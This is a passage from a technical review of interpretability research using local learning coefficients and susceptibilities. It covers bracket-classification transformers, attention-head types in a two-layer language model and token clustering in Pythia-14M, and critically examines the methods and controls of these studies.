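The strings at one extreme were rejected strings that would be correctly nested without two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())()))`. Wang and Murfet call these "almost nested". These strings raised the excess loss more at Nested than at Equal-Count, so adding them should favour Equal-Count.

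At the other end, the strings with the largest gaps were correctly nested, but Wang and Murfet could find no clear pattern in them. They turned to rejected strings with nearly as large a gap, which they call "almost equal". In these, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the height tends to be below zero for more steps than it is above. An example is )())(), whose height goes −1, 0, −1, −2, −1, −2. Adding such strings should favour Nested.

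Both rules reject both kinds of string, so adding these strings to the training data with their correct labels does not determine how a network will classify a withheld string like ))((.

Elliott and Murfet explain that they used the gap to find extreme strings, then described those strings in words and generated many more like them. They did not use the formula for h to set the weights in this experiment, so the retraining tests a hypothesis drawn from the susceptibilities about two kinds of string, not the formula itself.

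For the Almost Nested dataset, Wang and Murfet removed 36,600 of the original rejected strings and added two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For Almost Equal, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. By these figures, the Almost Equal dataset is about 9,000 strings larger than the original and contains slightly more rejected strings than accepted ones. About 500 in 100,000 random strings are almost nested, and about 3,700 are almost equal. The changes therefore raised almost nested strings from roughly 0.25% of the training data to 18%, and almost equal strings from about 2% to 37%. These changes are large, whereas the theory is about infinitesimal ones.

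### A correct prediction and a failed one

Wang and Murfet first measured the LLCs of the 15 three-layer networks on all three datasets. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, combining ten sets of starting weights with ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | LLC at Equal-Count solutions | LLC at Nested solutions | Mean accuracy of new networks on withheld strings |
|---|---|---|---|
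| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Hardly changes | Rises substantially | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | Falls | Falls much more | 0.497 |

The LLCs changed as predicted on the Almost Nested data. These 15 networks differ only in their random seeds, so depth and weight decay can't explain why the LLC rose for some and not for others. However, five of the 15 were also used to select the strings, so the check is only partly independent.

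Wang and Murfet expected the Almost Equal data to raise the LLC at the Equal-Count solutions, but the LLC fell everywhere. Because it fell most at the Nested solutions, the difference between the two still moved in favour of Nested, as intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a first-order theory.

There are at least two other possible reasons, and one is how they selected the strings. A large gap between the responses doesn't guarantee that the response at Equal-Count is positive. A string with responses of −1 at Equal-Count and −5 at Nested has the same gap as one with responses of 4 and 0, but adding the first string lowers the excess loss at both solutions. Selecting by the gap supports a prediction about the difference between the two solutions, and that prediction succeeded.

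The other reason is that the susceptibility tracks the original loss as the posterior shifts, whereas an LLC on new data uses the new loss throughout. The two can therefore move in opposite directions. If a single weight w has loss kw²/2, with nβ = 100 and γ = 500, and extra strings raise k from 1 to 1.5, the estimated LLC on the new data rises from 0.083 to 0.115. The original loss, averaged over the new posterior and multiplied by nβ, falls from 0.083 to 0.077, so the susceptibility is negative. The signs differ even for arbitrarily small changes in k. This also weakens the successful prediction, since a positive susceptibility at Nested did not by itself imply that the LLC there would rise.

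### What retraining adds

All 100 networks trained on the Almost Nested data learned Equal-Count. Networks trained on the original data had learned a mixture of the two rules, with Equal-Count more common. Replacing strings that both rules reject with others that both reject was therefore enough to eliminate the other rule.

The shift towards Nested was weaker. The mean accuracy rose from 0.310 to 0.497, and more networks learned Nested, but many still didn't. If the runs were independent, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors even with the largest spread in accuracy that these means allow. The runs share seeds, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is an unlikely explanation. According to Wang and Murfet, the effect was weaker because almost equal strings were less rare in the original data, so each added string changed less.

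The retraining also tests whether gradient descent follows the posterior, which the mathematics doesn't settle. The shift was in the predicted direction in both cases, but the proportions are harder to reconcile with the posterior. If Nested networks score about 0.9 and Equal-Count networks 0, a mean of 0.310 implies that about a third of the networks learned Nested. If the networks were draws from the posterior, odds of two to one would correspond to an LLC difference of only 0.06, ignoring the terms that don't grow with n. A much larger difference would make one rule very rare. Either the two LLCs are nearly equal, the neglected terms matter, or training doesn't produce solutions in proportion to their posterior mass.

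*Math for AI safety* lists developing a theory that predicts generalization beyond the training distribution as an open problem, because researchers can currently learn which extrapolation gradient descent has produced only by examining the model after training. Wang and Murfet predicted the direction of a change for one task, but they needed trained models that followed each rule to do so.

### A missing control

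Wang and Murfet compare their two new datasets only with the original. They have no control dataset in which the same number of rejected strings were replaced with strings chosen without using susceptibilities. Both new datasets involve replacement and repetition but have opposite effects, so replacement or repetition alone is unlikely to explain the results. But the comparison doesn't show that the susceptibilities were needed to find effective strings.

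A researcher might have arrived at similar strings by reasoning about the two rules. In an almost nested string, the height falls below zero only at the last two brackets, so a network that checks for negative heights has little evidence to use, while one that compares the totals needs only the final height. In most almost equal strings, the height is often below zero but ends only two away from it, so the nesting error is more conspicuous than the difference in totals. A useful control would be a dataset designed from this reasoning alone, with the same number of replaced strings and copies.

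The theory suggests another control. Each region's posterior mass is an integral of exp(−nβL) over that region, apart from the prior. Differentiating its logarithm shows that a small shift in the data changes the log odds of Nested over Equal-Count at the rate

nβ · ( ⟨ΔL⟩_EQ − ⟨ΔL⟩_N ),

where ΔL is the loss on the added strings minus the loss on the original data, and each average is over the posterior near one solution. To favour Nested, one would add strings that have a higher average loss near Equal-Count than near Nested. This needs the same draws as the susceptibilities but no covariance. If strings chosen this way worked as well, the success of the retraining would say little about the covariance in particular.

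Changes in the loss could also explain part of the effect. Wang and Murfet report how the LLCs change on the new datasets, but not how well the existing networks fit those datasets. The networks that represent Nested accept about 9% of the withheld strings, so they follow the rule imperfectly and might also misclassify some almost nested strings. If so, their loss would rise on the new data, and the term n(L_EQ − L_N) could disfavor them far more than any change in the LLC.

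### Recognizing the rule from training strings

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities only on training strings, but they used the withheld strings to decide which networks represented each rule. They show that the two groups respond differently, and that the difference is informative enough to guide a change in the data that steers new networks. Identifying the rule an unknown network follows is a separate task, and they don't report how accurately the responses would classify a network that played no part in choosing the strings.

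They distinguish the two groups by how the LLC changes between datasets, and draw no conclusion about the rules from the LLC on the original data alone. If the posterior explains why most networks learned Equal-Count from the original data, Equal-Count should have a slightly lower LLC on that data, but sampling error could easily hide a difference as small as 0.06.

Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network had learned from its attention patterns on strings like those in training, which provides a standard for comparison. Some heads give consistently more, or consistently less, attention to positions where the height is below zero. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% scored above 0.5 on the withheld strings. However, a third of all networks that scored above 0.5 had no such head.

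They then tested predictions on networks left out of the fitting, using the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen non-Nested one.

| Predictor | AUROC, random held-out networks | AUROC, unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a head that tracks negative heights | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
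| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last row shows that a good score can be misleading. The training settings alone could predict the rule better than attention patterns could when the same settings had appeared among the examples, but they were almost useless for predicting it on new settings. A classifier based on susceptibilities would also have to work on new settings, and it would have to justify the extra computation, since attention patterns require no sampling.

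### Networks that share a rule but work differently

Li and colleagues also found that networks that follow the same rule can work differently internally. They distinguish two kinds of head that track negative heights. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to positions where the height is below zero. Sign-matching heads do so only if the final height is negative, and otherwise attend more to positions where the height is zero or above. Both kinds are more common in networks that follow Nested.

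An ablation that makes every head attend equally to all earlier positions makes networks with violation-detecting heads worse at rejecting the withheld strings, but makes networks with sign-matching heads better at it. The attention patterns therefore helped the first group follow Nested and hindered the second. On strings of the training kind, the same ablation lowers accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so an ablation study using only those strings would barely detect either kind of head.

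Wang and Murfet's comparison doesn't address this difference, because it averages the responses of three Nested networks and uses the whole network's loss as the observable. An experiment could measure individual heads' susceptibilities on the training strings and test whether they separate the two kinds. That would be closer to a test of mechanism than separating Nested from Equal-Count, which are different functions.

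## Refined learning coefficients of attention heads

Wang and colleagues introduced refined LLCs to study individual attention heads in a small language model. Ordinary text has no withheld strings that would reveal how a head works, so they used attention patterns and ablations as evidence of each head's mechanism. They then checked whether the LLCs sort the heads in the same way.

### Sixteen heads and their labels

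The model is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers, the blocks of simple units that follow the attention heads in most transformers. It has about 3 million weights and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and it was trained for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) had already tracked the LLC of the whole network through the same run and divided it into five stages. In the first two stages, the network learns common pairs of tokens and then longer multigrams. In the next two, it develops previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and then the induction heads that depend on them. In the last stage, it converges.

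A label such as 1:6 gives the layer and the head, both counted from zero. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token, and 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. Wang and colleagues call the other eleven heads "multigram heads".

To see what each head contributes, the researchers replaced its output with its average over the data (a mean ablation). From 100,000 training samples, they collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose the most. A program compared each token and its context with templates for repeated sequences, matching brackets and common combinations of tokens. For head 1:5, 98% of the tokens closed a bracket, quotation mark or similar delimiter. For head 0:7, only 23% matched the bracket templates, and the researchers chose its label by reading the examples.

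These labels don't depend on any LLC, so they provide an independent check on the LLCs. But they depend partly on ablation, which gives ablation an advantage in comparisons of how well the two methods recover the labels.

### Curves that cluster by type

Wang and colleagues estimated every head's weight-refined LLC at checkpoints throughout training, which gives one curve per head. The curves start out alike and then separate. To sort them, the researchers joined each head's curve on the Pile to its curve on computer code from GitHub. Within each layer, they then ran K-means, which divides the curves into a chosen number of groups, each built around an average curve.

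With two clusters, four clustering methods all separate the two induction heads in layer 1 from the six multigram heads. A random pair of the eight heads would match the induction heads about 4% of the time (1 in 28). With four clusters, the multigram heads fall into three pairs. Heads 1:3 and 1:5 form one pair, and both complete paired constructions. Head 1:5 closes brackets and quotation marks, while 1:3 finishes phrases such as "neither … nor". The other two pairs don't match any obvious difference in the tokens that the heads help to predict.

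The clusters match the head types less closely in layer 0. With two clusters, the multigram head 0:0 is grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, either 0:0 or 0:5 splits off, depending on the clustering method. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye because the standard measures of cluster quality worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. In this layer, the match between clusters and types depends partly on that choice.

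Head 0:0 also shows why the clusters depend on whole curves. After 8,500 steps it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and it later became an ordinary multigram head, so its curve covers both periods. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have clustered the heads confidently without seeing how the LLCs changed over training. The method therefore needs checkpoints from the whole run, and it sorts heads partly by when they learned. Two heads with the same mechanism could have quite different curves if one formed much later.

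In layer 1, multigram heads with a higher final LLC tend to have memorized more multigrams. To measure this, the researchers counted the distinct patterns among each head's 1,000 most affected tokens. Heads that follow a simple procedure, such as induction or bracket matching, have lower values. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as an amount of information, although the correlation is based on only six heads. A low final LLC does not identify a head's mechanism, since induction and bracket-matching heads both have low values.

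### The two induction heads on code

At the end of training, heads 1:6 and 1:7 have nearly equal weight-refined LLCs on the Pile. Wang and colleagues then measured the LLC of the whole network on other data. On scientific abstracts, stories or other human languages, it follows almost the same curve as on the Pile, only shifted up or down. On code, the curve has a different shape, so code was the more promising choice for comparing heads.

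The researchers predicted that on code, the induction heads would have higher LLCs, because code often repeats variable names and syntax, and that heads storing multigrams uncommon in code would have lower ones. Both predictions were correct. The LLCs of the two induction heads also diverged, with 1:6 well above 1:7. From this, they predicted that 1:6 specializes in the kinds of repetition common in code.

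To check, they ablated each head and examined the contexts where the loss rose most. For head 1:6, these contexts more often involved punctuation and special characters, as predicted. The evidence consists of examples and the researchers' interpretation of them. They don't report a count or blind rating that would show how large the difference is.

The curves on code also suggested that the heads formed at different times, since the curve for 1:7 peaks several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. Wang and colleagues checked this with the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. The score falls when a network gets better at using earlier text. They ablated each induction head in turn, so that a fall in the score would show when the other head started to work. In both cases, the fall coincided with the peak in the other head's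 curve.

### One mechanism on different data

*What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* describes induction heads as performing a match-and-copy operation, and asks why a network has more than one. By this description, heads 1:6 and 1:7 have the same mechanism but apply it to different text.

The weights a and b in the two-weight example showed the same pattern, although both entered the loss in exactly the same way. Doubly refined LLCs can therefore differ even if a single mechanism is serving different data.

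The estimates can also differ because some patterns are more common in code. By the earlier formula, the estimate for a weight with loss kw²/2 rises with k, while the exact LLC does not. If k is proportional to how often a pattern occurs, then doubling the pattern's frequency could raise k from 5 to 10, and the estimate from 0.21 to 0.30 at the study's settings. The higher estimate for head 1:6 might therefore mean only that the patterns it handles occur more often in code. Differences in weight scale, which can cause the false alarm described earlier, are a less likely explanation because they would normally make the heads' estimates differ on the Pile too.

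A finer definition of mechanism might still distinguish the heads. Head 1:6 might detect a match using different features of the earlier text, or respond only when the repeated token is a symbol. The LLCs on code are a reason to check for such differences, but they can't show whether they exist. One could test for them by giving both heads the same repeated sequences, some made of words and some of symbols, and comparing where they attend and what they copy.

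Ablation also distinguishes the two heads, since the lists of most affected tokens differ, and producing these lists takes one ablation per head and no sampling. The ablation score most comparable to the LLC on code would be the average rise in loss on the same code data after ablating each head. Wang and colleagues do not report this score, so it is unclear whether it would have separated the heads just as well.

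### Finding the multigram circuit

The study's other main result concerns how the layers work together. A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams, but more complex ones may require a head in layer 1 to use information from a head in layer 0. Wang and colleagues suspected that some heads switch from simple multigrams to these more complex ones during training.

This is why they used a one-layer transformer's predictions as the target for some of their doubly refined LLCs, so that these LLCs concern only relatively simple patterns. They resemble the LLCs on the Pile early in training but begin to diverge from them in the third stage, when the LLCs for the one-layer target start to fall for the multigram heads in layer 0 but continue to rise for those in layer 1.

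The induction, previous-token and current-token heads also show large relative falls. These are easy to explain because the heads all predicted simple multigrams early in training and later took on other roles. The fall in the layer 0 multigram heads was more surprising, since ablations suggested that they predict multigrams throughout training. The researchers hypothesized that these heads had switched to supporting the layer 1 multigram heads.

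This LLC can fall even if a head has forgotten nothing. Once the two-layer network predicts better than the one-layer model, its weights are no longer at a minimum of the loss that measures the difference between the two models. Damaging a head that handles complex patterns can then make the network more like the one-layer model, which lowers this loss and therefore the LLC estimate. The fall would still suggest that the head does something a one-layer model can't, but the head might also retain the simple multigrams.

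Comparing checkpoints gives more direct evidence of forgetting. After 8,500 steps, the words most affected by ablating head 0:7 included "Fitzgerald" and "transient", which the network builds from several tokens. By the end of training, such words were no longer among the most affected, and those that were resembled the ones for the bracket-matching head 1:5. Similarly, head 0:0 at first helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". Head 1:0 later took over this role, leaving 0:0 with words that end in the same letters, such as "Santiago".

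To test whether head 1:5 depends on layer 0, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which isolates the effect of one component on another:

1. They ran the network with all the layer 0 multigram heads ablated and saved the output of 1:5.
2. They ran the intact network on the same text, but put the saved output in place of the normal output of 1:5.
3. They measured how much the loss on closing brackets increased.

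In the second run, the layer 0 heads otherwise work as normal, so any increase in loss comes from the information that 1:5 did not receive from them.

The procedure increased the loss on nested brackets from about the time when the LLCs had suggested a change of role. It also increased the loss on non-nested brackets somewhat in the fourth stage, but this effect was small by the end of training. Head 1:5 therefore seems to depend on layer 0 for nested brackets and to process non-nested ones mostly on its own.

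This test used synthetic sentences and ablated the layer 0 multigram heads as a group, so it doesn't show how much 0:7 contributes. Evidence for other connections comes from K-composition scores, which measure how strongly the weights that produce a later head's keys read from the directions in which an earlier head writes. These scores rise together between multigram heads in the two layers during the fourth stage. Wang and colleagues call this cooperation between heads the multigram circuit. The scores depend only on the weights, so they show that information can pass between the heads, while the path patching shows that one of the heads uses information passed this way.

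The refined LLCs prompted the search for this circuit, and interventions provided most of the evidence for it. Jesse Hoogland, who co-wrote the study, gave a similar account in an interview with Filan (*38.2*, 2024) and added that the team still did not fully understand the model.

### Comparison with curvature and ablation

Wang and colleagues also computed several measures that need less computation or are more familiar. The most successful was the trace of the Hessian H, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. One can estimate it without building H by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are 1 or −1.

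For the whole network, the trace showed some of the boundaries between stages but missed the one between the second and third. For individual heads, it partly separated the types, but its curves were noisier than the LLC curves and their peaks were harder to identify. On code, it was noisier still and gave no clear additional information, which the researchers think may be a fault of their procedure. However, the trace's results depended little on the settings, whereas the LLC required careful tuning.

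Some agreement between the two is to be expected. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures k₁, k₂ and so on, the earlier formula for a single weight becomes a sum:

λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβkᵢ / (nβkᵢ + γ).

At the study's settings, a direction with curvature kᵢ well below 7 adds about 0.075kᵢ to the estimated LLC. A direction with much higher curvature adds about 1/2, however steep it is. The estimate is therefore roughly proportional to the trace when all the directions are gentle, but steep directions affect it only through their number. A few very steep directions can dominate the trace while adding little to the LLC, so the two measures can disagree.

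The other two measures based on second derivatives were less informative. The researchers computed the trace of the Fisher information matrix only for the whole network, where it looked like a noisier version of the Hessian trace. Half the rank of the Hessian is a lower bound on the LLC at a minimum, which makes the rank attractive in theory. But estimating the rank requires a threshold below which a curvature counts as zero, and two ways of setting the threshold gave different curves. These results, which the researchers call inconclusive, are not good evidence that the LLC is better than a well-estimated rank.

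The ablations replaced a head's output with zero, its average, or its output on another text (resampling). At the end of training, resampling scores ranked the heads in almost the same order as LLCs did, and Hessian traces gave a similar order. So on the training data, the final LLCs added little to the ranking from ablation, which takes much less compute. The measures differed more in their curves over training. For much of the run, ablation scores made head 0:0 look like a separate type, which fits its early attention to spaces, while its LLC curve better indicated that it would end up as a multigram head.

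The two induction heads compare as follows:

| Measurement | Result for heads 1:6 and 1:7 |
|---|---|
| Final LLC on the Pile | Nearly equal |
| LLC curves on the Pile and code, clustered | Together, apart from the other six heads; separate if there are enough clusters |
| LLC on code | 1:6 higher at the end, with a later peak |
| Ablation scores over training | 1:7 clearly unlike the multigram heads, 1:6 less so |
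| Tokens most affected by ablation | More punctuation and special characters for 1:6 |
| Hessian trace over training | 1:7 has a later peak than the other heads; 1:6 could pass for a multigram head |

The LLC curves group head 1:6 with the other induction head more clearly than the ablation scores or the Hessian trace do. Ji and colleagues later made similar comparisons in Pythia-1B, a much larger model.

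### Other training runs

Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture three more times with different random seeds. Each type of head had a similar curve across runs, and clusters fitted to the original run mostly sorted the heads of the new runs correctly. However, in one run a previous-token head joined the current-token cluster, and in another the current-token head didn't stand out.

This is stronger evidence for the clustering than the original match, because the researchers didn't adjust the clusters to the new runs. The comparison of two induction heads is harder to replicate. Two of the four runs produced only one induction head, which leaves one new run with a pair. Wang and colleagues do not discuss whether code separates that pair. The multigram circuit likewise rests on a detailed study of the original run. (Baker and colleagues later measured susceptibilities in the same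 network and the three additional ones.)

### How far to trust the order

As noted earlier, Wang and colleagues trust only the order of their estimates. The order is enough to support the claim that head 1:6 is above 1:7 on code, but not the claim that the two are nearly equal on the Pile, which depends on the size of the difference. Exact LLCs don't respond to the frequency of a pattern in the way the estimates do, so the true values could already differ on the Pile.

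Such distances depend heavily on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports estimates for a single trained model that varied by orders of magnitude when only the localization strength and step size changed, and recommends keeping both constant in any comparison. Wang and colleagues list one set of values for the whole study, which makes comparisons between the heads fairer but doesn't show that the heads would keep the same order under other settings.

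Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, counted how often LLC estimates put two networks in the right order. They used deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in succession and whose LLCs can be calculated exactly. Samplers that adapt the step size to each weight got the order right more often than plain SGLD, which Wang and colleagues used, and over a wider range of step sizes. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, many of its runs diverged.

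They then estimated weight-refined LLCs for attention heads in a four-layer language model, where the true values are unknown. An adaptive sampler gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the adaptive sampler failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. This was a different network with its own settings, so the result doesn't show that the original curves are wrong. Those curves also agree with the head types across four runs, which suggests that they contain a real signal. The gap between 1:6 and 1:7 on code has less support of this kind, so it would be sensible to repeat that measurement with an adaptive sampler and several values of γ.

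## Susceptibilities of small language models

To sort attention heads by type, Wang and colleagues needed refined LLCs from checkpoints throughout training. Baker and colleagues used only the final checkpoint of the same two-layer transformer and tried to sort its sixteen heads by comparing how they respond to individual tokens. They then looked for the same grouping in the three networks trained from other random seeds.

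### The response matrix of sixteen heads

Baker and colleagues chose 20,000 tokens at random from each of more than a dozen datasets, including computer code, patents, legal opinions and emails. For every token in its context, they estimated the per-sample susceptibility of every head. This gave each layer a response matrix with eight columns and over a quarter of a million rows. They standardized the columns and applied principal component analysis, which writes the response of head j to token t as a sum:

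x_tj = s_t1·a_1j + s_t2·a_2j + …

Each term is one component. The loading a_1j measures how strongly head j contributes to the first component, and the score s_t1 measures how strongly token t does. The first component explains as much of the variance as a single term can, and each later component explains as much as possible of what remains.

To interpret a component, the researchers counted how many of the tokens with the largest scores fitted each of six patterns: the start, middle or end of a word, spacing, a closing bracket, and an induction pattern. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens that has already appeared in the context and whose second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general. A network therefore has to use the context to predict the second token.

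| Component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word ends, induction patterns and closing brackets (positive); word starts and spaces (negative) | All heads, about equally |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word ends (positive); induction patterns (negative) | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 (positive); the other eleven (negative) |
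| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets (negative), with other patterns that differ between layers | Five positive heads, including 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 |

Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as word segmentation, because finding word boundaries is one of the first problems a language model has to solve.

The five heads with positive loadings on the second component make up the induction circuit. They are the two induction heads and the previous-token and current-token heads that work with them. Induction patterns have negative scores on this component, and a negative score times a positive loading gives a negative contribution, which means support under the earlier sign rule. So the induction circuit supports induction patterns more than the other heads do, and the other heads support word ends more than the induction circuit does.

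The third component is harder to interpret. Its group of heads includes 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, which earlier ablations had shown help to match brackets, but also 1:4, whose role is unclear. Head 1:4 helps to predict web addresses and verb-particle phrases, which Baker and colleagues suggest could count as loose kinds of bracketing. The third component also barely stands out from the ones below it. In layer 1, it explains 0.11% of the variance, while the five remaining components average about 0.07% each. The second component, at 0.39%, is much more distinct.

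### What a share of two per cent means

The second component is a small correction to a large shared response. Each standardized column has a variance of 1, so the square root of a component's share of the variance gives its typical contribution to an entry. In layer 1, this is about 1 for the first component and 0.06 for the second. If the first component gives every head in the layer a response of +1 to some induction pattern, the second might change this to 0.94 for an induction head and 1.06 for a multigram head. Both values are positive, so by the sign rule both heads suppress the pattern, though the induction head suppresses it less.

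Something similar happens in the measurements on patents. The multigram heads in layer 1 respond more positively to induction patterns than to tokens in general, and the induction head 1:6 does too, but to a lesser extent. The induction circuit therefore expresses induction patterns only relative to the other heads.

The negative loadings of the other heads aren't strong evidence of suppression either. Principal component analysis makes the loadings of different components orthogonal, so the products of matching loadings sum to zero. Since the first component has nearly equal loadings, those of the second must sum to roughly zero, and some heads would have negative loadings even if no head suppressed anything. The effect of context length is better evidence. Responses generally rise as the context grows, and beyond about ten tokens they rise fastest in the layer 1 multigram heads. One would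 expect this if these heads suppress induction patterns, since longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, but Baker and colleagues say they have no full explanation.

The size of the common response may follow from the way the susceptibility combines two kinds of chain. As explained earlier, one chain moves only the head's weights and the other moves the whole network. Take a simple loss, L = (k/2)·Σwᵢ², and let example z have ℓ_z − L = ½·Σmᵢwᵢ², so that mᵢ measures how much more z depends on weight i than the average example does. Write M_C for the sum of mᵢ over the d weights of component C and M_rest for the sum over all other weights. Without the penalty for distance, the formula from the section on estimation gives

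χ̂_z = ( d·M_rest − 2·M_C ) / ( 4(nβ)²k ).

(For the two-weight example, d = 1, k = 1, M_C = 1 and M_rest = −1, which gives the earlier value of −3/(4(nβ)²).)

If a head has 1,000 weights, the coefficient of M_rest is 500 times as large in magnitude as the coefficient of M_C. Each head is a small part of the network, so M_rest is nearly the same for all heads, and their columns are similar. In this model, the first component would mostly show how easily disturbances anywhere in the network damage the prediction of a token. To isolate what is particular to a head, we can write M_rest as the total for the whole network minus M_C, which makes the numerator d times the total, minus (d + 2)·M_C. Subtracting the part common to all heads leaves a value that is negative when the head matters more than usual for the token.

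On this account, the differences between heads are expected to be small, and they make up less than 5% of the variance in layer 0 and less than 1% in layer 1. They may still matter, but their small size is a reason not to interpret raw signs head by head. The model is much simpler than a transformer, and the account could be checked directly by analysing the two terms of the estimate separately.

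A small component also needs stable estimates. Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten independent samples of 20,000 tokens per dataset and found that the loadings and pattern percentages hardly changed. This tests sensitivity to the choice of tokens but not to the sampling of weights. Each head's column comes from its own four chains of 100 draws, so an error in those chains would affect the whole column, and adding tokens would not remove it.

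The other three networks provide a stronger check. In all four networks, the heads with positive loadings on the second component are those of the induction circuit, although their positions vary. The layer 1 induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7 in the original network, 1:0 in the second, 1:6 in the third, and 1:1 and 1:3 in the fourth. Randomly picking the correct number of layer 1 heads in each network would identify all of them about once in 50,000 attempts, so sampling error is very unlikely to produce this agreement.

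### Checks against simpler measurements

Susceptibilities can provide information that a token's loss and the effect of an ablation do not. For heads 0:0 and 1:2, Baker and colleagues compared per-token susceptibilities on code and on mathematics problems with the change in loss after setting the head's output to zero, and found negligible correlations. The susceptibilities also had very little correlation with the token's loss before ablation. In one legal text, the susceptibilities of head 1:4 clearly mark the repeated sequences, while neither its ablation effects nor the loss shows them.

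The measurements are therefore not redundant, but a low correlation doesn't show which is better, since noise would also correlate weakly with ablation. The comparison covers only two heads, neither in the induction circuit. It also uses the full susceptibilities, in which the common response (the first component) makes up nearly all the variance. An ablation concerns one head, so it would be fairer to compare it with what remains of the susceptibilities after removing that component. If the remainder correlated strongly with ablation effects, the analysis would have revealed little that ablation could not.

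Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with each head's direct effects on token scores and found almost no relation. They calculated the direct effects by multiplying the matrix that produces a head's output by the matrix that turns the network's final vector into token scores. When they averaged both quantities for each token, the sign of the slope differed between heads. This counts against a simple reading of "expression" and "suppression" as pushing a token's score up or down, which would predict negative susceptibilities for the tokens a head promotes and positive ones for those it demotes. But the test leaves out indirect effects through later heads, which are the main way a previous-token head contributes to induction.

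Averages over whole datasets can also hide a head's sensitivity to the data. On general web text, the responses of most heads are close to zero. For head 0:0, this is because positive values totalling about 128,000 and negative values totalling about 130,000 nearly cancel.

On code, by contrast, head 0:1 has an unusually negative response. The sum of its negative values is about 60,000 larger in magnitude than that of head 0:0, and the space token accounts for roughly 17,000 of this. Code contains many spaces, and head 0:1 responds to them more strongly than head 0:0 does, so part of the difference between the heads comes from this one token rather than from code in general.

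Another check repeats the sorting with responses to whole datasets at 29 points in training. The first three components then explain 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance. The second again separates the layer 1 multigram heads from the induction heads, and it explains a much larger share of the variance than before. However, 0:1 is the only layer 0 head that loads strongly on it, so it doesn't recover the induction circuit as a single group. These responses are averages of the per-token ones, so the agreement tests the choice of data and checkpoints more than the susceptibility itself.

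### Heads that work together

The main strength of the result is that the principal component analysis did not use the labels of the heads. But Baker and colleagues knew the labels when they interpreted the components, and they included induction among the six patterns they counted. The earlier LLC study had also identified the types of head in the other three networks. A stricter test would be to identify the induction heads of an unfamiliar network from its responses before looking at their attention patterns.

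The second component groups heads that work together on a pattern in the data, even when they compute their outputs by different mechanisms. Previous-token, current-token and induction heads attend to different positions, but all three types have positive loadings on this component because they contribute to the same predictions. The component also doesn't distinguish the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, from each other.

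Knowing which heads work together can still help researchers find a mechanism. Wang and Murfet later re-weighted training data along the second component to test whether this would change how the circuit develops.

### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

One can compare rows of the response matrix instead of columns. Baker and colleagues had noticed that the same token can produce quite different responses. In scientific papers, head 0:0 usually responds positively to "to" as an English word and negatively to the same token in a typesetting command for an arrow. Head 1:7 responds positively to a slash in a web address but negatively to one that means "or".

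*Towards Spectroscopy*, by Gordon and colleagues, extends this to 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 datasets. The researchers measured how 32 components of Pythia-14M responded to each token. As in the smaller transformer, a single direction accounts for most of the variance, here 71%. The researchers removed most of this variance by subtracting each token's mean response across the 32 components, which leaves the differences between the components' responses to that token.

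Next they linked each token to the 45 others with the most similar responses, giving closer pairs heavier links. They then looked for groups with low conductance, which for a small group is the weight of the links leaving it divided by the total weight of its members' links. If the members' links weigh 100 in total and 20 of that leads outside, the conductance is 0.2. Random groups have a conductance close to 1, because nearly all their links lead outside. They searched from one token at a time, and each time they either found a group with low conductance or discarded the tokens around the starting point as part of a large undivided mass.

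This produced 510 clusters. A language model wrote a description of each, and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their tokens.

Some clusters separate uses of the same token by role. For example, an asterisk is in one cluster when it marks multiplication and in another when it marks emphasis, and opening and closing quotation marks are also in different clusters. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w when they stand for variables after a multiplication sign, or "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

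Gordon and colleagues take separations like that of the asterisk to indicate distinct computational mechanisms. Their own theory supports a weaker conclusion. They describe the data by modes, which they obtain from a table of the probability of every next token after every context. Suppose three kinds of context are equally common after a full stop. The first always leads to a capitalized word, the second always leads to a new line, and the third leads to either with equal probability. A singular value decomposition (which breaks a table into a sum of simple patterns) gives two modes. One is the average of the two continuations, and the other is the contrast between them, in which the ambiguous context has no weight. The response to a token z is then

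χ_z = Σ s_α(z)·χ_α − constant,

where α runs over pairs of a context pattern and a continuation pattern. The coefficient s_α(z) depends only on the data, while χ_α is the network's response to the pair.

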